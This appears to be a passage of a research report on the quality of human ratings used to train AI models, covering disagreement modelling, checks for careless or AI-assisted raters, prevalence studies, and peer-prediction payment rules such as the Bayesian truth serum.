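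Research on how much demographics explain is mixed, as Ivey and colleagues acknowledge. Some datasets show substantial differences between demographic groups and others show very little. The choice of category also affects individual raters' competence scores, because each run of NUTMEG produces its own set. A rater could look reliable when grouped by age and unreliable when grouped by education, and the model provides no way to choose between the two scores.

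Ivey and colleagues reply that NUTMEG is most useful when there is already reason to think groups differ. For coding help, experience is a more plausible source of disagreement than gender, and asking about experience is less intrusive. They also suggest combining NUTMEG with groups inferred from ratings, though they have not tested this. A project can check any grouping by predicting hidden ratings with and without group membership, much as Jin and colleagues chose the number of preferences. If knowing the group does not improve the predictions, there is little reason to score raters separately by group.

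### Small groups and coordinated cheats

Collecting more ratings at random is an expensive way to get enough from a small group. If beginners make up 10% of raters, a project that assigns work at random needs 30 ratings per reply to get an average of three from beginners. Assigning three beginners to each reply directly costs far less. Ivey and colleagues likewise recommend that each group cover enough items. When they trained models, they left a group's answer blank if nobody from that group had rated the item, which is safer than filling it in.

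Cheats who coordinate are harder to deal with, because these methods treat agreement as evidence of a shared view. Ten accounts that copy one another's answers can form a very tight cluster. They can also outnumber the honest raters in a small group defined by background. If ten of a group's 15 members copy the same answers, NUTMEG will treat those answers as the group's truth and give the five honest members low competence scores.

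Tian and Zhu concede that their method may fail if all the raters cheat together, but argue that crowdsourcing depends on trusting the majority anyway and that single-truth methods make the same assumption. This is a reasonable defence of trusting a large majority, but that assumption gives little protection against collusion once a project also trusts small groups.

Items with known answers provide some independent evidence about raters. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) models honesty separately from skill and uses such items to help find people who deliberately answer wrongly. It also describes people who do this only on the harder of the questions they can answer correctly, so easy test questions alone would miss them.

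The helpfulness project could require every group to tell plainly good replies from plainly useless ones before accepting the group's other answers as a valid view. Honest beginners and professionals would pass, while accounts that copied random clicks would fail. But ten accounts using the same capable AI tool would also pass, and their ratings could look exactly like those of ten people with similar tastes.

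## Finding careless or dishonest work without relying on disagreement

A project can check a rater's work without comparing it with other raters' by looking at whether the rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again, how long they spend on each reply, how much their scores vary and whether they can explain those scores. These checks do not directly penalise unusual opinions, but each one misses some cheats and fails some honest raters.

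| Check | Whom it catches | How a cheat passes | How an honest rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same item again, after a delay | Random clickers | Always answers 4 | Has a weak preference, or has learned something since |
| The same request in other words | People who react to a keyword | Always answers 4 | Sees a real difference between the wordings |
| The same pair in the opposite order | People who always pick the left reply | Always picks the longer reply | Finds the two replies nearly equal |
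| An instruction to give a particular answer | People who don't read the form | Uses an AI tool, or watches for such instructions | Misunderstands it or thinks it is a mistake |
| Time per item | People who click straight through | Leaves the page open | Reads fast, or spots a fatal fault in the first line |
| Longest run of one answer | People who always answer 4 | Alternates between 3 and 4 | Gets a batch of equally good replies |
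| A written reason | People who have not read the reply | Pastes in a chatbot's reason | Writes briefly or struggles with the language |

### Asking the same question twice

Repeated items work best for catching random clicking. On a five-point scale, a random clicker gives the same score twice 20% of the time and comes within one point 52% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were and later saw some pairs again in the opposite order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original. A random clicker would have a 14% chance of doing this on three repeats and about a 0.1% chance on ten. Someone who chose at random between 3, 4 and 5 would have an 8% chance on ten, and someone who answered 4 every time would always pass.

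The raters in that study were much less consistent with each other, with agreement scores ranging from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form. A project would expect this pattern from people with stable but different views, although a one-point margin is too generous to prove that the raters held such views.

A stricter test fails many honest people when the items are hard. Suppose every honest rater repeats 74% of their answers, the rate Abercrombie and colleagues found for offensive language, and a project requires at least seven of ten repeated answers to match. About a quarter of honest raters would fail, while 17% of people who answer by flipping a coin would pass. Clear items are better to repeat, because honest raters seldom change their minds about them.

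Raters can also fail a repeat test because they have improved. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. In the first round, agreement between raters had been close to zero or negative. Some texts had first-round scores more than 50 points apart, and gaps that large tend to shrink on a second attempt even if nobody has learned anything. Still, both raters would have done badly on a check that compared them only with their own earlier scores, because they had moved towards a shared standard.

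Even stable raters do not reproduce their scores exactly. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), raters judged the same images again after five months, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different raters. Repeating items also lengthens the job. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can increase carelessness and lead tired people to relax their standards.

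Repeating a pair of replies with their order swapped catches annotators who always choose the reply on the left. They look consistent when the order stays the same, but contradict themselves on every swapped pair. Someone who picks at random contradicts themselves on only about half the pairs.

### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

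| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

Some of these conflicts are not inconsistencies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65 of those. In the other 70, the rater was scoring a different reply to the same prompt, so a different score may have been right. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in a way that should have affected the score.

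Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the medians that inconsistency is routine and does not come from a few unreliable people. PluriHarms supports this, since the median rater's rate is close to the overall rate. In PRISM, the median is almost three times the overall rate. This could happen if the raters with the most pairs were far more consistent than the rest, or if the median excludes raters who had no conflicts, so the PRISM median is weak evidence about the typical rater.

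To find out what the conflicts meant, the researchers took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same and sorted them into four types of response.

| Type of response | Cases | Example of conflicting scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but must answer | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same exchange of greetings | Exclude it or give it less weight |
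| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | 90 and 59 for agreeing to drop the subject of slavery | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the rater is confused or inattentive | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the form or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | Use it for training |

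The types are useful because they call for different remedies, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is. All 44 cases come from pairs the researchers had already selected for conflicting scores. The researchers also relied heavily on the topic of the conversation to sort the cases, so the finding that every conflict over generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the method. One rater scored a correct answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) 89 and then 15. The researchers call this a non-attitude because no fault in the reply explains the drop, but a slip of the mouse or an inattentive click would produce the same scores.

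PluriHarms tested whether wording affected the scores by using three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. Raters gave 281 pairs of scores. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In another pair, one prompt asked how a security researcher would take an app apart without exploiting it, and the other came from someone studying how to test systems for weaknesses. A rater who scored these 93 and 12 may have been careless or may have trusted one person more than the other. With only three pairs, one poorly matched pair can change the 16.7% considerably.

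The remaining four pairs are a better test of carelessness, because one prompt in each pair was clearly more harmful than the other. People can reasonably disagree about how much more harmful it was, but not about which prompt was worse. In 31 of 392 cases (8%), the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

### What a consistency filter removes

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores on average 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

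The limits of the scale could also explain this result. A rater who gives every dangerous prompt a 95 can't be inconsistent on those prompts, while one who uses the whole scale easily can. Selecting for consistency may therefore select for severity, whether or not severe raters are more careful. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so the researchers would need to make that comparison before attributing all of the 18.6% to inconsistency. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

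Inconsistency is weak evidence of bad faith. Someone who picks numbers from 0 to 100 at random will give answers at least 15 points apart on about 72% of pairs. If honest raters do so on 36% of pairs, one such conflict raises the probability that a rater is picking at random from 10% to only 18%. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so a project could not have used them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that conflicts persisted among people who passed attention checks.

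A rater who consistently misreads a criterion still passes tests that repeat, reword or reorder questions. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether groups of raters use an item differently.

### Fatigue and strain

Consistency checks can also miss problems that affect the rater on both occasions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stressful work may change which replies people prefer. A rater who has spent weeks reading distressing conversations might start to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. Two ratings made during that period would agree with each other, and so would ratings from colleagues with the same workload.

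The paper models the preference for one reply over another as an average over raters' states. Suppose rested raters like two replies equally, while strained raters favour the warmer one by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale and so choose it 73% of the time. If half the ratings come from strained people, the warmer reply wins 62% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.47 points between the replies. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make that estimate more precise. If strain instead shifted raters' preferences in unrelated directions that balanced out, its effect would shrink with more data, as ordinary noise does.

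Shared conditions also reduce the independent information in the data. If 15 raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging their ratings is only as precise as averaging about six independent ratings.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but the paper does not measure the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about people who compare replies. They suggest that strain could carry over when workers move between the two kinds of work, or arise from the comparisons themselves.

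The helpfulness project could look for such an effect by sending the same replies to randomly chosen raters at the start and end of their shifts. It would need to record breaks, hours worked and the material each rater had already seen, which preference datasets usually leave out. If scores drift in one direction late in a shift, shortening shifts is a better response than removing the raters whose scores drifted.

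### Attention checks, timing and long runs

Survey researchers have studied careless answers for decades. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) cites simulations in which having 5% or 10% careless respondents was enough to bias results. It divides checks into direct ones, which add special questions, and indirect ones, which look for odd patterns in the ordinary answers.

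Direct checks include bogus statements, such as "I have never used a computer", and instructions to choose a particular answer. Both can confuse careful people or make them feel distrusted, and some respondents have a defensible reason for the "wrong" answer. Goldammer and colleagues cite studies in which many people who failed such checks were not careless. A check that resembles the real work is less likely to cause this problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical responses, which any attentive person should score as fully similar. In a project that asks which reply is better, an identical pair works only if the form lets raters declare a tie.

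Response time separated careful from careless people very well in several experiments that Goldammer and colleagues review. For AI replies, the project has to allow for length. A 300-word reply takes most people over a minute to read, so a rater who scores dozens of them in five seconds each has not read them. One fast answer is much weaker evidence, because a rater can judge a reply in the wrong language at a glance. Comparing each rater's times on long and short replies can also expose someone who waits a fixed 40 seconds before clicking, since people who read the replies usually take longer over the long ones.

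Time records are often crude. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) calculated working time from the gaps between submissions, dropping gaps of less than a minute as probable skips and those of more than 20 minutes as probable breaks. It notes that this method may be imprecise. Subtler timing patterns can mislead even specialists. One group of researchers suggested from response times that bots might have entered one of their datasets. A critic showed that the patterns were not enough to establish this, and the researchers accept the criticism in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*.

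Checking for long runs of the same answer can catch a rater who always answers 4, who passes every repeat test because the answer never changes. Fleisig and colleagues found that most known spammers in two datasets gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and that the minority who could be identified tended to give fixed answers.

A run of identical scores can be longer on some jobs than on others before it looks suspicious. If 60% of honest scores are 4s, the longest run of 4s in 100 replies will usually be about seven or eight, compared with three or four if 30% are 4s. Mixing replies of very different quality in random order breaks up honest runs, which makes it easier to spot someone who gives every reply the same score.

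In survey research, honest and careless people can give similarly long runs of identical answers. *More than just noise* separated careless respondents from attentive ones with a question that told them which answer to choose. The longest run of identical answers averaged 15.2 in the careless group (standard deviation 9.4) and 9.3 in the attentive group (standard deviation 4.2). If both sets of runs roughly followed normal curves, a cut-off of 15 would catch about half the careless respondents and wrongly flag about 9% of the attentive ones. If one person in ten were careless, about 60% of those flagged would be attentive. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites earlier advice to treat runs of more than seven as careless, a limit below the attentive group's average in the other survey.

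Reported detection rates may also be too optimistic. Goldammer and colleagues cite a study in which indirect checks caught careless answers from real people far less often than computer-generated random answers. Each check detects one kind of carelessness, so researchers generally recommend using several together, according to *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*. The project should then look for people who fail more than one check. If it acted on any single failure, four independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of honest raters would together flag almost 19% of them.

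### Written reasons and signs of AI use

Asking raters for a written reason lets the project check whether they read the reply. A rater who writes "The plan puts the museum on a day when it is closed" has probably read it, while "clear and helpful" would fit almost any reply. But chatbots can easily write specific reasons, and rewarding long, detailed explanations will favour chatbot-written ones.

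For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded what 250 participants typed, copied and pasted during a short survey about drones. They suspected AI use if a participant copied a passage of the survey and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. For one open question, suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for other answers. The suspected AI answers were also more similar to each other.

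Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one of the 153 others. The suspected AI users also seemed to take longer over the survey, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although that difference could be due to chance. A filter for fast answers would have missed most of them. On a reading question that the leading chatbots answered correctly, 67% of suspected AI users were right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

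The differences in these comparisons could reflect two different workforces as much as AI use. From the reported rates, about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others came from Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. The researchers also had no way to confirm who had used AI.

At least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk may have used AI even when copy and paste were blocked, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked not to use it, but with 50 people in each group, that is a difference of only four people.

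Writing style is a poor basis for accusing a rater of dishonesty. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI-generated ones. Of those 44, 64% had relied on an AI-like writing style to identify them, and only 20% had heard it from the workers themselves. Honest people can also write in that style, especially if they use a grammar checker or translation tool. Using these tools may break the project's rules, but the judgement can still be the rater's own.

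### How common AI use is among raters

The most direct recent report on the people who train AI systems is *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The report does not give the rate at which contractors use AI.

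The documents tell reviewers to look at the overall pattern of a person's work, to avoid AI detection tools because they are unreliable, and not to tell contractors what raised suspicion. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. This contractor used no AI, so a search for AI-written text would not have found the sabotage. Dismissals show that the problem exists, but their number depends on both how many people cheat and how hard reviewers look.

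Measured rates of AI use come mostly from surveys. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared keystrokes with submitted answers to find text that people could not have typed. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for fully automated respondents, a much narrower category than people who consult a chatbot.

| Source | Participants | What it counted | Rate |
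|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 50 on Prolific, mid-2025 | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 on Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | 928 on Prolific, mid-2025 | Answers the person had not typed | About 9% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | 5,200 on ten platforms | Fully automated responses | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |

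The two Prolific figures for assisted answers agree well, although the 8% represents only four people. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* gives a higher estimate, with reported use close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a research group describes signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to its own studies and cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to. These are the worst cases each source reports, so they are not typical rates.

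The low figures for full automation also need a caveat, because Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). In tests, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 that people completed. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders cannot check the tool. The automated responses it found probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were mostly poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers tested outperformed people on nearly every quality measure. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* also found large differences between seven platforms.

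For the helpfulness project, the choice of recruitment platform will probably matter more than any single detection method. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the differences in human quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of automation or AI assistance. Platforms that recruit their own participants had the best quality and, despite higher prices, the lowest cost per acceptable response.

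None of these studies measured AI use among people who score or compare AI replies for a living. These raters face more supervision than survey participants, but their work is longer and involves more reading. A survey participant who uses a chatbot usually has to paste its answer into the form, whereas a rater who asks a chatbot for a score only has to click a number. If the rater showed the chatbot a screenshot, there is no copied or pasted text for the project to detect.

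## Paying for honest answers that cannot be checked

No check catches everyone who clicks at random or copies a chatbot's score, so a project may also try to make honest work pay better. Many do the opposite by tying pay or further work to agreement. Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for each choice that matches another rater's. Someone who prefers the shorter of two replies, and knows that 70% of raters prefer the longer, expects 3 cents for an honest answer and 7 cents for a false one. If every rater learns this and answers accordingly, the project will record perfect agreement on the longer reply, even though 30% of raters prefer the shorter one.

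Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can verify, and describes payment for matching other people's answers as, in effect, a guessing game. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph has a better chance of being paid if they write "lynx", because the other players probably won't know the species. A chemist paid this way to rate an assistant's reply has the same reason to ignore an error that most raters would miss.

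### Pressure on AI raters

Working conditions can make guessing more attractive. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of workers said they were paid while no tasks were available. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those with an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their jobs.

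Higher pay doesn't necessarily bring job security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more for training AI models but remain easy to replace. Raters who depend on the next batch of work and don't know how the company scores them have good reason to give the answer that seems safest.

Some instructions let raters admit what they don't know. According to Android Authority, Google told contractors to rate the parts of a prompt they understood and to add a note if they lacked the expertise. A bonus for agreement would undermine that instruction by rewarding a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. The survey figures show that raters are under pressure, but not how often they change an answer to match others. Evidence on how people respond to such payments comes mainly from experiments.

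### The Bayesian truth serum

Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, explain that a payment rule cannot make honesty a rater's best response when the other raters are honest if it uses only each rater's answer to one question and the project knows nothing about raters' beliefs. The project can get more information by asking raters for a prediction or by comparing their answers across several items.

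Drazen Prelec took the first approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of raters will give each possible answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(share who gave the rater's answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(rater's predicted share / actual share)

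total = information score + α × prediction score

The average prediction is a geometric mean, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of the prediction score. Suppose raters predict that 20% will prefer the shorter reply, but 30% do.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reply | 20% | 30% | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Longer reply | 80% | 70% | ln 0.875 = −0.13 |

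The minority earns more here because its answer was more common than predicted. The prediction score is 0 for an exact forecast and negative for any other. Predicting 20% and 80% here scores about −0.03.

Raters should earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes short replies might expect 35% of raters to agree, while someone who likes long replies might expect only 15% to prefer short ones. The person who likes short replies therefore expects more raters to choose them than the average prediction, and so expects to earn more by giving that answer. Researchers at MIT have applied the method to artistic judgements, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

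The argument depends on raters starting with the same beliefs about the population and revising them only in light of their own opinion. It fails for a rater who knows that their taste is rarer than people think. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter reply, and expects 10% of raters to agree but the average prediction to be 20%. The honest answer then has an expected information score of ln 0.5, or −0.69, while the false answer has an expected score of ln(0.9 / 0.8), or 0.12. The method therefore rewards surprisingly common answers, which does not always protect minority opinions.

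It also doubles the number of questions, and it needs a large group because with three raters, the actual share who give an answer can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Later versions work with as few as two or three people. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, at least one of these versions pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer without looking at the item.

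### Peer prediction across several tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh instead use each rater's answers to other items. Their method belongs to a family called peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of their peers. For a yes-or-no question, the reward is

reward = 1 if the two raters match, otherwise 0, minus the agreement expected by chance

The project calculates chance agreement the same way as in Cohen's kappa, but from items that only one of the two raters judged. If chance agreement is 56%, a match scores 0.44 and a mismatch scores −0.56. The project can convert these scores to money and add a fixed amount so that nobody's pay is negative.

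A rater who always answers "helpful" earns nothing on average. If the other rater says "helpful" 80% of the time, the two match 80% of the time, and the rule subtracts the 80% expected by chance. If everyone always answers "helpful", they match every time and the rule subtracts 100%. A rater who flips a coin also earns nothing on average. But suppose half the replies contain an error, and two raters each judge 90% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently. They match 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so they earn an average of 0.32 per reply.

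Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium (no rater can gain by changing strategy alone) and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that each item has a hidden correct answer, that careful raters are right more often than not, and that raters do not know who else is judging the same item. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that one dishonest equilibrium pays equally well, because raters who all reversed their answers would match just as often. A successor, Correlated Agreement, handles questions with more than two answers. It can count a 4 and a 5 as agreement if raters give those scores to the same items more often than chance would predict.

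These assumptions suit factual questions much better than questions of taste. In the earlier example, where the same 30% of raters always prefer shorter replies, those raters lose an average of 0.20 per pair by answering honestly. They could earn 0 by flipping a coin or 0.20 by choosing the longer reply. Adding clear pairs reduces the penalty for honesty, but these raters still earn more by lying. If all honest raters agree on half the pairs, the minority earns 0.15 per pair by answering honestly and 0.35 by giving the majority's answer on the other half.

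The rule also does not stop shortcuts that depend on the item, such as always picking the longer reply without reading. If each honest rater prefers the longer reply on a random 70% of pairs, an honest rater earns 0.08 per pair, while a rater who takes this shortcut earns 0.20. If everyone takes it, they each earn 0.50.

### What paid online workers did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested an earlier form of peer prediction on Mechanical Turk, with 1,988 people playing 861 games. In each round, players secretly received M&M's or gummy bears from one of two types of house, which gave out the sweets in different proportions. Each player then claimed to have received one or the other. Under peer prediction, a player's reward for the round depended on their own claim and those of one or more other players. Players earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward over 20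 or 30 rounds.

| Pay rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% of games settled on M&M's |
| Both claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% settled on gummy bears |
| Identical claims are unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
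| Fixed payment, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Players could not message each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. When both claims paid equally, players tended to settle on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said in an exit survey that they had done this deliberately. Changing the rule discouraged identical claims but did not make people honest.

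The experiment shows that people can learn to coordinate for money, but its design favoured fixed pay. Players knew without effort which sweet they had received, whereas a rater has to read a reply to form an opinion. The instructions also said that false claims were acceptable and did not point out that honesty could be an equilibrium. The experiment did not test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, under which identical claims earn nothing.

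The case for incentives is stronger when the aim is to increase effort. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which people had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. They could do extra, unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the correct box as clues. The researchers fully explained the rewards. People paid through bets on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than people on fixed pay, but fewer than people paid for being right. A related rule, the Peer Truth Serum, brought small but statistically significant improvements in data from paid online workers and in students' grading of each other.

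Most experiments that claim to test the Bayesian truth serum leave out the formula and just tell people that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people making real donations gave away 44% of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. The assurance about honesty lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

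These results show that the assurance can reduce exaggeration, but they are weak evidence that the formula does. The assurance may also be false, because honesty earns the most only if the method's assumptions hold. Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without the assurance, showing participants only their scores. The participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the experiment went on, which is better evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty.

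### Incentives for preference data

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how many comparisons a company must check before it can sensibly pay for quality. They assume that a rater judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. On three preference datasets, even an idealised test needed 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to detect low effort reliably, because many pairs were closely matched. They propose paying raters for repeating their own choices instead of matching an expert's.

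The next table applies their formulas to a rater who picks at random on a fifth of pairs. The last column shows roughly how many checks are needed to tell that rater from a fully careful one, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

| Test | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an expert when opinion splits 70 to 30 on every pair | 58% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
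| Repeat a choice, if careful raters repeat 95% | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Repeat a choice, if careful raters repeat 74% | 74% | 69% | 950 |

The 74% is the rate Abercrombie and colleagues measured for judgements of offensive language. Paying for repetition is fairer to raters with unusual tastes, but much of its statistical advantage disappears if honest raters often change their minds. It also encourages raters to follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer reply, because they can then repeat every choice. The model does not cover this because it assumes that careless raters guess at random.

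Liu and colleagues prove that as a company checks more comparisons, it approaches the ideal outcome faster with a bonus proportional to the measured score than with an all-or-nothing bonus. With four times as many checks, the remaining loss falls to about a quarter with the proportional bonus, but only to a little less than half with the all-or-nothing one.

An all-or-nothing bonus can also reward dishonesty even when honesty has the highest average score. If honest work always scores 5, while a false strategy scores 10 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, honesty has the higher average (5 against 4), but a bonus for scoring at least 8 rewards only the false strategy. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, find that no existing peer-prediction rule avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They propose a rule that does for questions with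 two possible answers.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) offers a similar guarantee for rankings. Each rater ranks several items and earns more for each pair of items that another rater puts in the same order. The proof covers standard models in which people's rankings vary around one shared order. In tests on simulated data and existing sushi rankings, the rule was more sensitive than the alternatives. But someone who knows their ranking reverses the usual one would still earn more by copying the majority.

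*Users as Annotators* (2025) judges the quality of unpaid users' feedback by whether they prefer the better of two models whose difference in performance is known. This avoids comparing users with each other, but it can give too little weight to someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style.

None of these payment schemes accounts for raters who care about what the AI system learns. If two raters score a reply 3 and a third thinks it deserves a 4, the third can raise the average from 3.33 to 3.67 by giving it a 5 instead. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard training can encourage such misreporting. Preventing it can make the final model worse, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

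### Choosing a payment rule

Lehmann does not yet recommend using these methods in practice, because the evidence is sparse and most of the rules are too complex for participants to understand. An incentive cannot work as intended if raters do not know what it rewards. In one of the peer-betting studies, the payment rule reduced participants' self-reported understanding.

Collusion is also hard to rule out. Suppose ten of 20 raters agree to give a false answer and to predict that only 1% of raters will give it. The other ten honestly choose the alternative and predict that 20% of raters will give the false answer. Under the Bayesian truth serum with α = 1, each colluder scores about 0.80 and each honest rater about −0.80.

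For factual questions, the helpfulness project can avoid the problem by checking a random sample of answers. If it verifies 5% of answers and pays $2 for each verified answer that is correct, a correct answer earns the rater 10 cents on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks too wasteful at large scale, so their rule is a reasonable alternative when verification is expensive.

For questions of taste, fixed pay that covers the time needed to read each reply is safer than a bonus for agreement. The project should tell raters that they will not lose pay or future work for a sincere minority answer, and its quality checks must be consistent with that promise. Fixed pay does not reward extra effort, so the project still needs the clear test items and reading-time checks described earlier.

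## Deciding whom to exclude

After its checks flag some raters, the helpfulness project has to decide whose ratings to drop. Careless ratings add noise, but removing honest ones can pull the results towards the majority's view. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues measured this trade-off on two datasets that still included raters whom the datasets' creators had marked as spammers.

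### Removing raters by their answers alone

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters in two datasets by MACE trust score, CrowdTruth quality score, average kappa and, as a baseline, a random number. They then removed people from the bottom of each ranking and tracked what changed. The first dataset was DICES-350, the smaller part of *DICES Dataset*, in which 123 people judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. The dataset's makers marked 19 of these raters as spammers. The second was a survey of Mechanical Turk workers from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Fleisig and colleagues used 207 people's answers to 16 of its questions, and 40 of those people counted as spammers.

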